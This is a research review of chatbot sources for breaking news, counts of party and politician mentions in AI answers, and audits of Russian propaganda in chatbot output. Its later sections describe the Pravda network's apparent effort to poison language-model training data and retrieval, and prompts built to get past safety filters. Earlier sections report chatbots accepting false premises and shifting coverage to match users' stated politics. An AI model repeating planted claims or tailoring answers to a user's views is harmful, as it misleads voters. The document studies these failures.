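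English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations in answers to Hindi questions, more than any Hindi news outlet. Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi, received 2.2%. Both shares are small, and the citations were spread over many sites. Two features of the test probably made the Hindi results look worse. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages, and the BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which are harder for chatbots in every language.

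English Wikipedia was also the most cited site in the test. Users write it, but its articles on breaking events mostly summarise and link to news reports, which makes it a very different source from an anonymous post on X. The paper gives no overall share for social media, though posts and videos sometimes appeared. One correct Grok answer about the death of the actor James Van Der Beek listed YouTube and Instagram alongside People and Today.

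Each question came from a published BBC article, so a professional journalist had always established the facts before a chatbot had to find them. The test therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots perform in the first minutes after an event, when social media may be the only source.

People also repeat rumours when they ask about breaking news. For four days, the researchers changed one fact in questions drawn from US and Canadian stories. One question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, the White House had started or completed according to the Heritage Foundation, but the BBC had attributed the 53% estimate to the Center for Progressive Reform. The accuracy of the four chatbots tested this way fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

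GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude noticed it in 78% of cases but answered correctly in only 46%. Grok noticed it in only 59% of cases but answered correctly more often than Claude, because its searches often turned up the right fact anyway. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so the scores are not error rates for ordinary use, but they suggest that a user who repeats a false rumour in a question may get an answer based on it.

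### Models with and without search in 2024

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at MIT, compared models that could search the web with models that could not. The models are now several generations old, but few studies have followed chatbots through a whole campaign. The researchers wrote 573 questions and worded each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front. They put the resulting 12,000 or so questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November, and collected more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

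Eight of the models had no internet access. The other four were a Perplexity model with its own search and versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro that the researchers had connected to Google Search. The researchers also ran those three models without search, so they could compare each model with and without it on the same day.

To track changes, they converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, a vector that roughly represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's vector **u** was from **m**, the average for that model and question over the whole period:

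distance = 1 − (**u** · **m**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**m**‖)

The distance is zero when an answer points in the same direction as the average and grows as the answer becomes less typical. A lasting jump in the distance shows that the answers changed on a certain date. The change may be unrelated to the news, because the measure also picks up wording. On 3 September, for example, several models without search changed at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been answering that it was "not possible" to predict vote shares accurately, and its answers now began with an apology.

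The models with search often varied more than their offline versions, but not always. In mid-September, Gemini 1.0 Pro with search gave the answer that voters trusted Kamala Harris more than Donald Trump on the economy. Over the next few days, it alternated between that answer and one that voters were split. The offline version kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate". The search version's answers seem to have changed in response to new polls or articles, although the researchers did not trace the change to any particular page.

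GPT-4o with search changed sharply in mid-October, but its answers to questions unrelated to current events changed too, so the campaign is an unlikely cause. Claude with search hardly changed at all. The researchers attribute much of this to their budget, which limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The search versions often used up that space restating the question, so many of Claude's answers were cut off before reaching the point and looked alike. Search let some models follow the campaign, but the study can't show how closely, and its published analyses don't cover which pages the models had read.

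### After Charlie Kirk's assassination

Chatbots gave many wrong answers in the two days after a gunman killed Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before officials released a name, and a dozen from the day after the killing in which it said Kirk was alive. Google's AI Overview named the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest, although the same search no longer did so the next morning. Perplexity's account on X called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario". According to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), which cites NewsGuard, the account also said Kirk had never been shot.

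None of these reports identifies the sources behind the wrong answers. The false names probably came from outside the models, since nothing in their training could have linked those people to the killing. Posts accusing uninvolved people were spreading on social media at the time, so Stockwell's explanation is plausible here. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misinterpreted web content, but that content could have been a social media post or an ordinary news story.

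The claims that Kirk was alive did not have to come from social media. A model answering from its training alone would have given the same answer, because Kirk was alive when the training ended. Grok also had access to correct reports at least some of the time. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes replies to several users that called the video a joke with added effects, and another reply that cited confirmation of the event by news outlets and President Trump. Old training data or a misreading of the video could explain the false answers just as well as social media could.

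A false AI answer can become a source. According to a copy of NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a list of people considered enemies of Ukraine. As proof, they cited a Google AI summary with the claim that he had been on the list since 2024. NewsGuard searched the list and found no such entry. A chatbot that later searched for Kirk and Myrotvorets could find pages that repeated the summary's mistake.

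### Grok during the fighting between Israel and Iran

Researchers know more about Grok's sources during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, because its answers appeared publicly on X and sometimes included their sources. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, covers 12 to 15 June. The group collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish and used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half were about misinformation and checking claims, which shows that people use a chatbot to check news as events unfold.

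One AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, claimed to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within a minute, and in some answers it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. At first, 31% of its replies said that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. Then a Community Note, a correction written and rated by X users, appeared under the post. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its earliest known sighting, and cited it 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic. Its accuracy improved, although some replies still treated the footage as real.

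Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Relying on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, Grok told several users that the video appeared to be real. The reports that Iran had attacked Israel were accurate, but they didn't show that this video was genuine. A chatbot can therefore get breaking news wrong without relying on social media, and in the airport case user-generated text had corrected Grok.

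Grok was more careful with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, it consistently said it could not verify the claim. This case may have been easier because the claim was written, so Grok did not have to judge a video.

Grok made similar errors during the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes how Grok identified old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza as a recent scene from Tehran. Grok also gave inconsistent answers about an AI-generated video of people pledging loyalty to a cardboard figure of Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's supreme leader. These examples don't show how often Grok was wrong, because a fact-checker collects failures.

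X also pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that critics say these payments encourage fake war footage. If they are right, false posts on X increase just when users most want Grok to check them.

### Access to platforms and news sites

xAI's published instructions encourage Grok to use its direct access to X. In a version from November 2025, quoted by Suzgun and colleagues, they tell Grok to search X deeply and widely, including for fast-moving events, and to look for sources that represent all sides. They also say that Grok's knowledge has "no strict knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's instructions for Claude take a different approach. They state a cutoff date and tell the model to say when it can't know about something later.

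Telling a model that it has no knowledge cutoff could lead it to treat old knowledge as current, which is the sort of mistake Grok seemed to make about Kirk. But this version of the instructions dates from after the assassination, and the researchers do not claim that the instructions caused any of the differences in their results. To test the effect of access to X, researchers would need to run Grok with and without that access, as a voting-advice experiment in Japan did.

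Since 2024, Reddit has had agreements with both Google and OpenAI that give them its posts through a data feed. A feed can deliver new threads quickly and in an orderly form, without relying on a crawler to find them. Having the feed doesn't oblige a chatbot to cite Reddit. OpenAI's deal can't fully explain why Reddit is prominent in ChatGPT's search results, since Amani and colleagues found it prominent in Grok's too. Along with real discussions, a feed could also deliver planted comments faster.

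News sites make deals too, and some try to keep AI companies out. The BBC uses robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers and has threatened Perplexity with legal action. In the same-day news test, Grok still cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that xAI may be more willing to collect pages from sites that object. Claude answered 90% of the questions correctly without citing the BBC once, because other outlets had the same facts. For widely reported stories, blocking seems to affect which outlets chatbots cite more than whether they get the facts.

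The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found that AI tools differed widely in which news outlets they cited. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT drew most on The Guardian, Reuters and The Independent, and used GB News and Al Jazeera more than the BBC. IPPR says that AI companies pay some outlets and prioritise their content, use content from others for free, and leave out some outlets that block their tools.

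Blocking does not always work, however. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Across the four tools that IPPR studied, an average of 34% of each tool's news citations went to a single outlet. A deal with that outlet, or a block by it, could therefore change much of what users see.

### How much social media chatbots cite

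Recent figures for social media's share of chatbot citations are scarce, and they don't measure the same thing. States United's 7.6% covers a mixed category of sites, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 20% comes from one chatbot's answers to leading questions. Neither organization separated breaking events from older subjects, so we can't tell from these figures whether social media's share rises when news breaks.

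Peec AI, a company that analyses AI search, found that chatbots cited Facebook more than any other source on British politics. Its prompts covered long-running issues such as immigration, health care and crime, so a lack of training data on breaking events is unlikely to explain why Facebook came first.

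## Counts of which politicians and parties are named

Peec AI's main finding about British politics was that in the spring of 2026 several AI systems mentioned Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, more often than Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister. Counting citations would not have revealed this, because a chatbot can name a politician without linking to a page about him, and a link to the BBC can support a paragraph about any party.

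Salience is how often a set of answers names a politician, party or issue. The term comes from research on news coverage, where it has a wider meaning. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (Damião, Franco and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts: how often news outlets mention someone, how prominently, and in what tone. Counts of chatbot answers mostly cover only the first.

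### How a salience audit works

Researchers start with questions that favour no party, such as "Who should I vote for in European elections 2024?" They put these questions to a system many times, extract every party and politician from the answers, and match each politician to a party. Then they work out each party's share of all the mentions and subtract the share they would expect it to have, which is the baseline:

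deviation = 100 × (mentions of the party ÷ mentions of all parties) − baseline

The result can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose a country has five parties, and a chatbot's answers about its election mention them 500 times. The Harbour Party gets 120 of these mentions, or 24%.

| Baseline | Expected share | Deviation (points) | The party's share looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% | +4 | A little high |
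| Last election | 12% | +12 | Much too high |
| Current polls | 24% | 0 | Fair |
| News coverage | 33% | −9 | Too low |

None of these baselines is neutral. Equal shares put a new party on the same level as the governing one, and adding five tiny parties to a list of five cuts each party's expected share from 20% to 10%. Vote shares from the last election favour parties that have since lost support. Polls measure current support, but voters may have good reason to hear more about the party in government, which has a record to defend. News coverage is closest to what a chatbot could have read, but using it as the baseline carries over any imbalance in the news. If newspapers give the Harbour Party a third of their coverage because its leader keeps insulting people, a chatbot that gives the party a third of its mentions will look fair.

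Audits also differ in whether they count mentions or answers. Suppose the 500 mentions came from 200 answers, and the Harbour Party appeared once in each of 120 answers. It then has 24% of mentions but appears in 60% of answers. Both figures are correct, but only the first can be compared with a poll. The average answer names two and a half parties, so the percentages of answers naming each of the five parties would add up to 250%.

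Most of these counts ignore tone, so five warnings from a chatbot about a party count as five mentions. Being named often may still help a party. Damião, Franco and colleagues cite a Danish study that found small differences in news exposure affected voting intentions, especially among undecided voters, and another study that found mostly negative coverage helped the UK Independence Party when it was a fringe party. They also cite a study of Austrian newspapers in 2013 that found no immediate effect. These studies all concern news coverage, and people may react differently to a name in a chatbot's answer.

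### Search engines and chatbots before the 2024 elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compared search engines and chatbots with all four baselines. It covered the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. Before the European vote, 25 bots (automated browsers that typed and scrolled roughly as a person would) searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, in English and in the local language. Before the US vote, bots searched from 15 counties, of which eight leaned Democratic and seven Republican.

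The bots collected about 4,360 first pages of search results. The researchers also gathered 205 chatbot answers, 128 about the European election and 77 about the American one. Some came from Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and the rest from a version of ChatGPT that could not. The study covers systems from 2024, and its chatbot sample is small even for that period.

The team counted names only in headlines and web addresses for the search engines, but in the whole answer for the chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names, and people checked all of the European results. The researchers then sorted the European parties into five families: radical left, mainstream left, Greens, mainstream right and radical right.

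Most search results on the European election named no party. Bing's results named parties least often, in 7% of cases. Among results that named a party, the radical right received 48% of mentions on Google, 49% on Bing, 57% on DuckDuckGo and 63% on Yahoo. The table shows how many percentage points the radical right's share on each system was above or below each baseline. The expected share is in brackets.

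| System | Equal shares (20%) | 2019 seats (16%) | Polls (23%) | News coverage (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +27.8 | +31.8 | +24.5 | +16.8 |
| Bing | +29.3 | +33.3 | +26.0 | +18.3 |
| DuckDuckGo | +36.7 | +40.7 | +33.4 | +25.7 |
| Yahoo | +42.7 | +46.6 | +39.3 | +31.7 |
| ChatGPT | +13.3 | +17.3 | +10.0 | +2.3 |
| Copilot | +3.1 | +7.0 | −0.3 | −7.9 |

All four search engines exceeded every baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of the gap. The news baseline is the hardest to exceed because the news already gave the radical right more attention than would be proportional to its poll numbers. For their earlier study, Damião, Franco and colleagues collected about 21,500 news items from popular outlets in the same five countries. The baseline uses the roughly half that named a party or politician in the headline or web address.

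The evidence for Google is weaker than it looks in the table. Five bots that send the same query from the same country at the same moment get nearly the same page, so their results aren't independent. The researchers therefore ran a second test that treated each query as one observation. The excess on DuckDuckGo and Yahoo remained statistically significant against all four baselines, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain it. Google's excess stayed about as large, at 15 to 30 points, but was significant only against the baseline of equal shares. Each language had only six queries, and one or two of them may have produced much of Google's total.

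### What the chatbots named in 2024

Copilot's answers resemble the Harbour Party example. The radical right received 23% of the mentions in them. This was higher than an equal share and its 2019 election result, level with its share in the polls, and lower than its share of news coverage. None of these differences was statistically significant.

ChatGPT gave the radical right a 33% share. In the simpler test, this was significantly above an equal share and the 2019 result, but not significantly above the polls or the news. In the test that treated each query as one observation, it was not significantly above any of the four. Damião and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, like the search engines, systematically favoured the radical right in Europe, but their data support this much better for most of the search engines than for ChatGPT.

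Both chatbots also named the Greens more than expected from the three real-world baselines, ChatGPT by 7 to 11 points and Copilot by 14 to 18 points. They named the mainstream right 9 to 13 points less than expected.

Part of this pattern could come from one of the researchers' questions, "What are the European Parliament parties?", because an even-handed answer to it could look biased in this audit. A good answer lists the seven political groups in the 2019–2024 Parliament. The study classed two of them, Identity and Democracy and the European Conservatives and Reformists, as radical right. Naming each group once would therefore give the radical right two mentions out of seven, or 28.6%, which is five points above its poll share. The Greens would get one in seven, or 14.3%, about six points above their poll share. Such a list can't explain the whole pattern, since it would also give the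 radical left 14.3%, and that group got only about 4% of ChatGPT's mentions.

The poll baseline is also flawed because the researchers counted mentions of parties from anywhere in the EU but compared them with seats and polls in the five countries. In Ireland, an answer that named Germany's AfD added to the radical right's total, although the radical right had hardly any support there. When someone asks who will win a Europe-wide election, large foreign parties belong in the answer. The news baseline is fairer in this respect because it also included foreign parties, and ChatGPT was only two points above that baseline.

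The chatbot data are also sparse and inconsistently documented. In each of the five countries, fewer than half of ChatGPT's answers named any party or politician, so its party shares rest on a few dozen answers. The main text lists the model as GPT-4o, but an appendix lists GPT-3.5 for the European answers. More than half of the European chatbot answers were collected through OpenAI's API, and the appendix dates these to 2 June 2025, a year after the election. If that date is right, most of the ChatGPT evidence doesn't show what a voter would have seen before the election.

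Refusals make the shares harder to interpret. If a chatbot declines to say whom to vote for but will list the parties in Parliament, its count comes mostly from such lists. The overall figure for ChatGPT is that it refused 10% of the European questions that the researchers typed in by hand, but the breakdown by country shows 17% in Ireland and 50% in each of the other four, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It refused none through the developer connection. Stockwell, the Alan Turing Institute researcher, said in May 2026 that chatbots had mostly declined political questions about a year earlier and now answered them readily. Counts from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to what a newer model names.

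### Parties and issues in the United States

The search engines and chatbots named the two main US parties about equally often. Republicans accounted for 51% to 55% of party mentions on the four search engines. ChatGPT split its mentions evenly and Copilot gave Democrats 53%, though both rarely named a party.

Damião and colleagues found that Republicans were significantly overrepresented on Google, at 3.6 points above their poll share, but Democrats were also 0.1 points above theirs. The two parties' mentions add up to 100%, while their poll shares add up to only about 96% because some voters were undecided or supported someone else. At least one party therefore had to exceed its poll share, even if the system was perfectly fair. Rescaling the two parties' poll shares to total 100% would have removed this problem and roughly halved the Republican excess.

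The researchers also asked which issues mattered most. They used Pew and YouGov surveys to sort issues by which party's voters cared about them more. On Google, 83% of issue mentions concerned subjects that mattered somewhat more to Republicans. More than half of Google's mentions were of the economy, which most voters care about. With the economy left out, Republican-leaning issues still accounted for 62% of the remaining mentions.

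The issues ChatGPT mentioned were much more balanced. About 39% of its mentions concerned issues that mattered more to Republicans, and 39% concerned issues that mattered more to Democrats. For Copilot, the figures were 52% and 40%. According to the paper's discussion, ChatGPT, like Google, emphasised Republican priorities, but that is true only of the most partisan issues, where ChatGPT mentioned immigration about twice as often as civil rights. Its overall mix of issues did not differ significantly from the importance voters gave them.

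Many earlier studies, most of them using political questionnaires, found that chatbots lean left. Damião and colleagues did not ask chatbots for opinions, so their results don't contradict those studies. A chatbot could agree with left-wing statements and still often name right-wing parties, perhaps because they are in the news or because it is criticising them.

The researchers could not find out why the radical right came up so often on search engines. People may search for these parties or click on stories about them more, or the parties may be better at getting their pages ranked. A page near the top also gets more clicks, which may keep it there. The researchers could not rule out deliberate changes by the companies either.

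### Farage and Reform UK in British answers

Peec AI's British study is more recent and much larger, but we know less about its methods. According to the Guardian article republished by Sylhet Mirror, Peec put 5,000 prompts to systems that included ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. It repeated the prompts over several weeks and collected more than 280,000 data points, or about 56 per prompt. Repeating the prompts shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't make the prompts more representative of what voters ask.

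Farage appeared more often than any other party leader. Among the other parties, Labour and the Liberal Democrats were more visible than the Conservatives and the Greens, although this varied by issue. Reform did better in answers about immigration and council tax, and Labour in those about the National Health Service.

Reports of the study said that Reform UK appeared in 88% of Google's AI Overviews and that Starmer appeared in 11% of ChatGPT's responses. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from a research group on misinformation at RMIT, an Australian university, put both figures in one sentence. They can't be compared, because one is for a party on Google and the other is for a person on ChatGPT. An answer about Labour's policies may well never mention Starmer. A useful comparison would need Labour's figure for AI Overviews or Farage's for ChatGPT, and the Guardian article gives neither.

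Even the 88% is hard to judge without figures for the other parties. If a user asks what the parties would do about council tax, a thorough overview will name all five main parties. Reform could therefore appear in 88% of overviews while Labour appears in 90%.

Malte Landwehr of Peec told The Guardian that Reform was "showing up significantly more than you would expect", but the article doesn't report what he expected. *The State of the Parties And the State of British Democracy*, a consultancy note (Mann-Benn, 2026), put five parties between 9% and 30% in the polls shortly before the local elections of 7 May 2026. Reform then gained more than 1,400 council seats, while Labour lost more than 1,100 (Michigan Public, 2026). Reform won roughly 28% of the 5,000 seats, according to RMIT.

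These results came too late to affect Peec's answers, but they show that Reform was one of the main contenders, so it made sense for chatbots to mention it often when asked about the coming elections. RMIT also points out that the figures may partly reflect how much coverage Reform already gets in the news stories that chatbots draw on. To measure that effect, Peec would have needed a news baseline like the one in the European study. RMIT's suggestion that being mentioned by chatbots may have contributed to Reform's success goes beyond the evidence, because Peec counted names and did not study voters.

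The wording of the prompts could also favour certain politicians. One prompt about the London borough of Sutton asked which political leaders were "strongest on immigration policy", which could mean the best policy or the strictest. ChatGPT put Farage first and wrote that his stance "resonates with voters prioritising very strict controls on immigration", so it seems to have taken "strongest" to mean strictest. The prompt also asked for leaders by name, so almost any useful answer would name some.

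Peec's overall ranking also depends partly on how many prompts it wrote about each issue. Suppose Farage appears in 70% of answers about immigration and 30% of answers about health, and Starmer appears in 40% and 60%. If six in ten prompts concern immigration and the rest concern health, Farage leads by 54% to 48%. If the proportions are reversed, Starmer leads by 52% to 46%, although the rates for each issue have not changed.

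Peec also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for tracking how visible brands are in AI answers. Yesilyurt (2026) writes in *Publish stats, get cited*, on the company's own site, that people at Peec discuss generative engine optimisation every day and keep looking for new tactics. A study that shows large differences in visibility and credits the winner's methods is good advertising for such a company, and Landwehr said that Reform must be "doing something right". Peec's interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want the full list of prompts and the figures for every party on every system.

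### Reform's Facebook comments as an explanation

Landwehr linked Farage's lead to Facebook being the most-cited source. He said Reform's approach was to leave comments with the same messages on large numbers of posts, and he did not think it was a coincidence that chatbots mentioned the party so often. Stockwell said more generally that language models tend to favour information that appears very frequently, in the media or elsewhere on the internet.

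Peec's study did not test this explanation. The company found many Facebook citations and many mentions of Reform, but the article doesn't say whether they occurred in the same answers, or whether the cited Facebook pages had comments from Reform supporters. Stockwell's point would apply equally to newspaper coverage of Reform, which could raise the party's count without any Facebook comments.

Facebook may lead partly because some prompts are about local issues. Councils, councillors and residents' groups often post on Facebook about matters that no newspaper covers. A search about policy in Sutton could easily return such pages, even if Reform had never commented on them. To test Landwehr's idea, researchers could compare answers that cite Facebook with answers to the same prompt that don't, and check what the cited pages say about each party. As with the Kalamazoo Beacon, removing the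 pages and asking again would be a stronger test.

Peec's ranking of sources combines citations from several systems. The BBC came second, followed by the UK Parliament's website and Wikipedia. But in January 2026, IPPR found that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions. Unless that changed by spring, most of Peec's BBC citations must have come from other systems. The Facebook citations could also have come mostly from certain systems. If Google made most of them, for example, Reform's comments on Facebook would do little to explain why ChatGPT put Farage first.

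Google replied that AI Overviews draw on a wide range of web sources to present information objectively, and that "being mentioned in an AI Overview is not an indication of bias". This is true of any single mention, and Peec's published figures leave out tone, but a large number of answers could still be biased when taken together. If Google's overviews named one party far more often than its rivals on questions where all of them had policies, that would need an explanation, even if each overview was accurate.

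### A smaller British study with a different winner

MHP Group, a communications firm, found that chatbots named Labour most often in their answers shortly before the same elections. The firm put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between 21 and 27 April, according to *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026). The questions came from a list of voters' priorities, from roads and bins to crime and the cost of living, and covered only the five largest parties. Labour appeared in 21% of answers, the Greens in 15%, Reform in 14%, the Conservatives in 10% and the Liberal Democrats in 7%.

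| | Peec AI | MHP |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Systems | Several, including ChatGPT and AI Overviews | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude |
| Named most | Farage, among leaders | Labour, among parties |
| Figure for Reform | In 88% of AI Overviews | In 14% of answers |
| Cited most | Facebook | Gov.uk |

The two results don't necessarily conflict. MHP's five percentages add up to 67%, so at least 33% of its answers named none of the five parties. That would make sense if many of the questions were about things like bin collections, which a chatbot can explain without mentioning politics. When a question did lead to politics, Labour had an advantage because answers about what the government is doing often name the governing party. Peec, by contrast, asked directly for leaders in its Sutton prompt. MHP also left out AI Overviews, which produced Peec's highest published figure for Reform.

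The questions probably also explain much of the difference in sources. The government website Gov.uk received 2,641 citations in MHP's study, compared with 953 for The Guardian and 912 for Parliament's website. ChatGPT cited Gov.uk about six times as often as Gemini or Claude did, so this combined ranking also depends heavily on ChatGPT. Barron describes the count as covering 100 answers, but that would mean an average of more than 26 links to Gov.uk per answer, which is implausible. The total more likely covers repeated runs on three chatbots over seven days.

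Whether the chatbots in MHP's study neglected Reform depends on the baseline. If the five parties' percentages are scaled to total 100%, Reform's share is about 21%, close to the 20% an equal split would give but well below the 28% of council seats it went on to win. Labour's share is about 31%, although it won only about a fifth of the seats (just over 1,000 of 5,000). Someone could use these numbers to argue that chatbots favour Labour, and could just as easily use Peec's to argue the opposite. In both cases, a fair comparison would have to account for the questions asked and which party was in government.

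MHP also found that nearly all the answers were neutral in tone, though Barron says the sources they cited leaned centre-left. Like Peec, MHP has something to sell, and its page promotes Maiven GEO, the optimisation service that did the analysis. The Greens and Reform were one percentage point apart, so with only 100 questions their order means little.

Neither study shows which party a chatbot would recommend. A chatbot can name Reform first because the question is about Reform, and then recommend another party or none.

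### Users who state their politics

Audits use neutral questions to avoid leading the chatbot, but voters often reveal which side they are on. To test the effect of this, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, gave models fixed sets of web pages about the 2024 US presidential election and varied the description of the voter asking. When the description stated a party identity, the attention answers gave a party shifted by up to 11.6 percentage points. Like most of the other counts, this one did not distinguish praise from criticism.

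The pages stayed the same, so the shift must have occurred when the models wrote their answers. Of the US pages, 92% mentioned both major parties, so the models had material on both sides. In ordinary use the gap could be larger or smaller, because a user's stated politics can also change what the chatbot searches for.

When the description only hinted at the voter's politics, the effect varied by model. This makes it harder to apply the results of a neutral audit to individual voters. A chatbot could match the polls exactly when it has no information about the user, and still give a Democrat and a Republican noticeably different amounts of information about each party.

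## Audits for state propaganda

To audit chatbots for state propaganda, researchers search their answers for a claim or news outlet already traced to a government. Counting how often chatbots mention a party doesn't show whether anyone set out to make them do so. Since March 2025, propaganda audits have found such claims or outlets at rates from 5% to about 70%, and most of these rates are for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. The largest audit, published in December 2026, supports the lower end of that range.

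### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers exclude the network's pages from its training data, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. PULSE-Z, a European media project, cites a lower estimate for 2024 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) of about 6,000 articles a day, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

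The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, found the sites hard for people to use, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. It suspected that the network's purpose was to flood language models with pro-Russian text, a tactic it named LLM grooming. This evidence of intent is circumstantial, since a contractor paid by the article might also produce millions of pages that are unpleasant to read. Some of the text has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training data, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

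### NewsGuard's 33%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false claims that 150 Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It worded each claim in three ways, which produced 450 answers in total. Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots* lists the three wordings as innocent, leading and malign. An innocent prompt asks a neutral question, a leading one assumes that the claim is true, and a malign one comes from someone who wants help spreading it.

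Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, gives a fuller breakdown. About 34% of the answers repeated the claim (most reports rounded this down to 33%), 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda site. Even if all 56 repeated the claim, nearly 100 of the roughly 150 answers that did so had no link to the network.

The chatbots could have picked up those claims elsewhere, since the Pravda sites mostly republish existing material, including the old story about secret American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had spread, not how often the network caused them to do so.

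The figure also can't show whether the propaganda reached the chatbots through training or retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentioned training data in its headline, while Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) also described flooded search results.

Including the malign prompts makes the number harder to apply to ordinary users. Helping a propagandist write an article is a different kind of failure from misleading a curious user, but a combined rate counts them together.

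### A much lower figure in April 2025

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed both NewsGuard's figure and its explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accused it of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders can't easily judge that last charge. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the disagreement is about how it classified the doubtful answers.

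On 22 April 2025, the researchers ran their own test of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the chatbots' ordinary public web pages. They entered 13 English prompts into each chatbot in four separate runs from Manchester and four from Bern, which produced 416 answers. They read every answer and recorded whether it confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

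Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed the claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt:

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Well-known claims, widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and about a third presented it as one of several conflicting reports. Only one answer explicitly identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

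NewsGuard found Pravda links in 12% of answers, and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8%. The audits differed much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims, which was 33% in NewsGuard's audit and 5% in the later study. The malign prompts and six additional chatbots in NewsGuard's audit could explain some of that gap, as could stricter coding in the later study.

The repeated runs added little information to the sample of 416 answers, because three of the four chatbots changed their verdict on the claim only 3% to 4% of the time when they got the same prompt again. If a chatbot's eight answers to one prompt count as a single observation, the study has 52 observations, and the margin of error around an estimate of 5% grows from about two percentage points to about six. Random variation in the answers still can't explain a gap of 28 points, but 13 prompts are too few to represent everything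 people ask about Russia.

The chatbots also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in close to a third of its 104 answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed the false claim, which was 13.5% of its own answers, although it almost never cited Pravda.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. They say a chatbot cites Pravda only when a user asks something very specific about a subject that reputable outlets have barely covered, and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. A question about a named laboratory in Armenia, for example, may bring up a Pravda story and little else. If grooming had worked, they reason, Pravda links would have turned up for all kinds of prompts, including those about famous claims.

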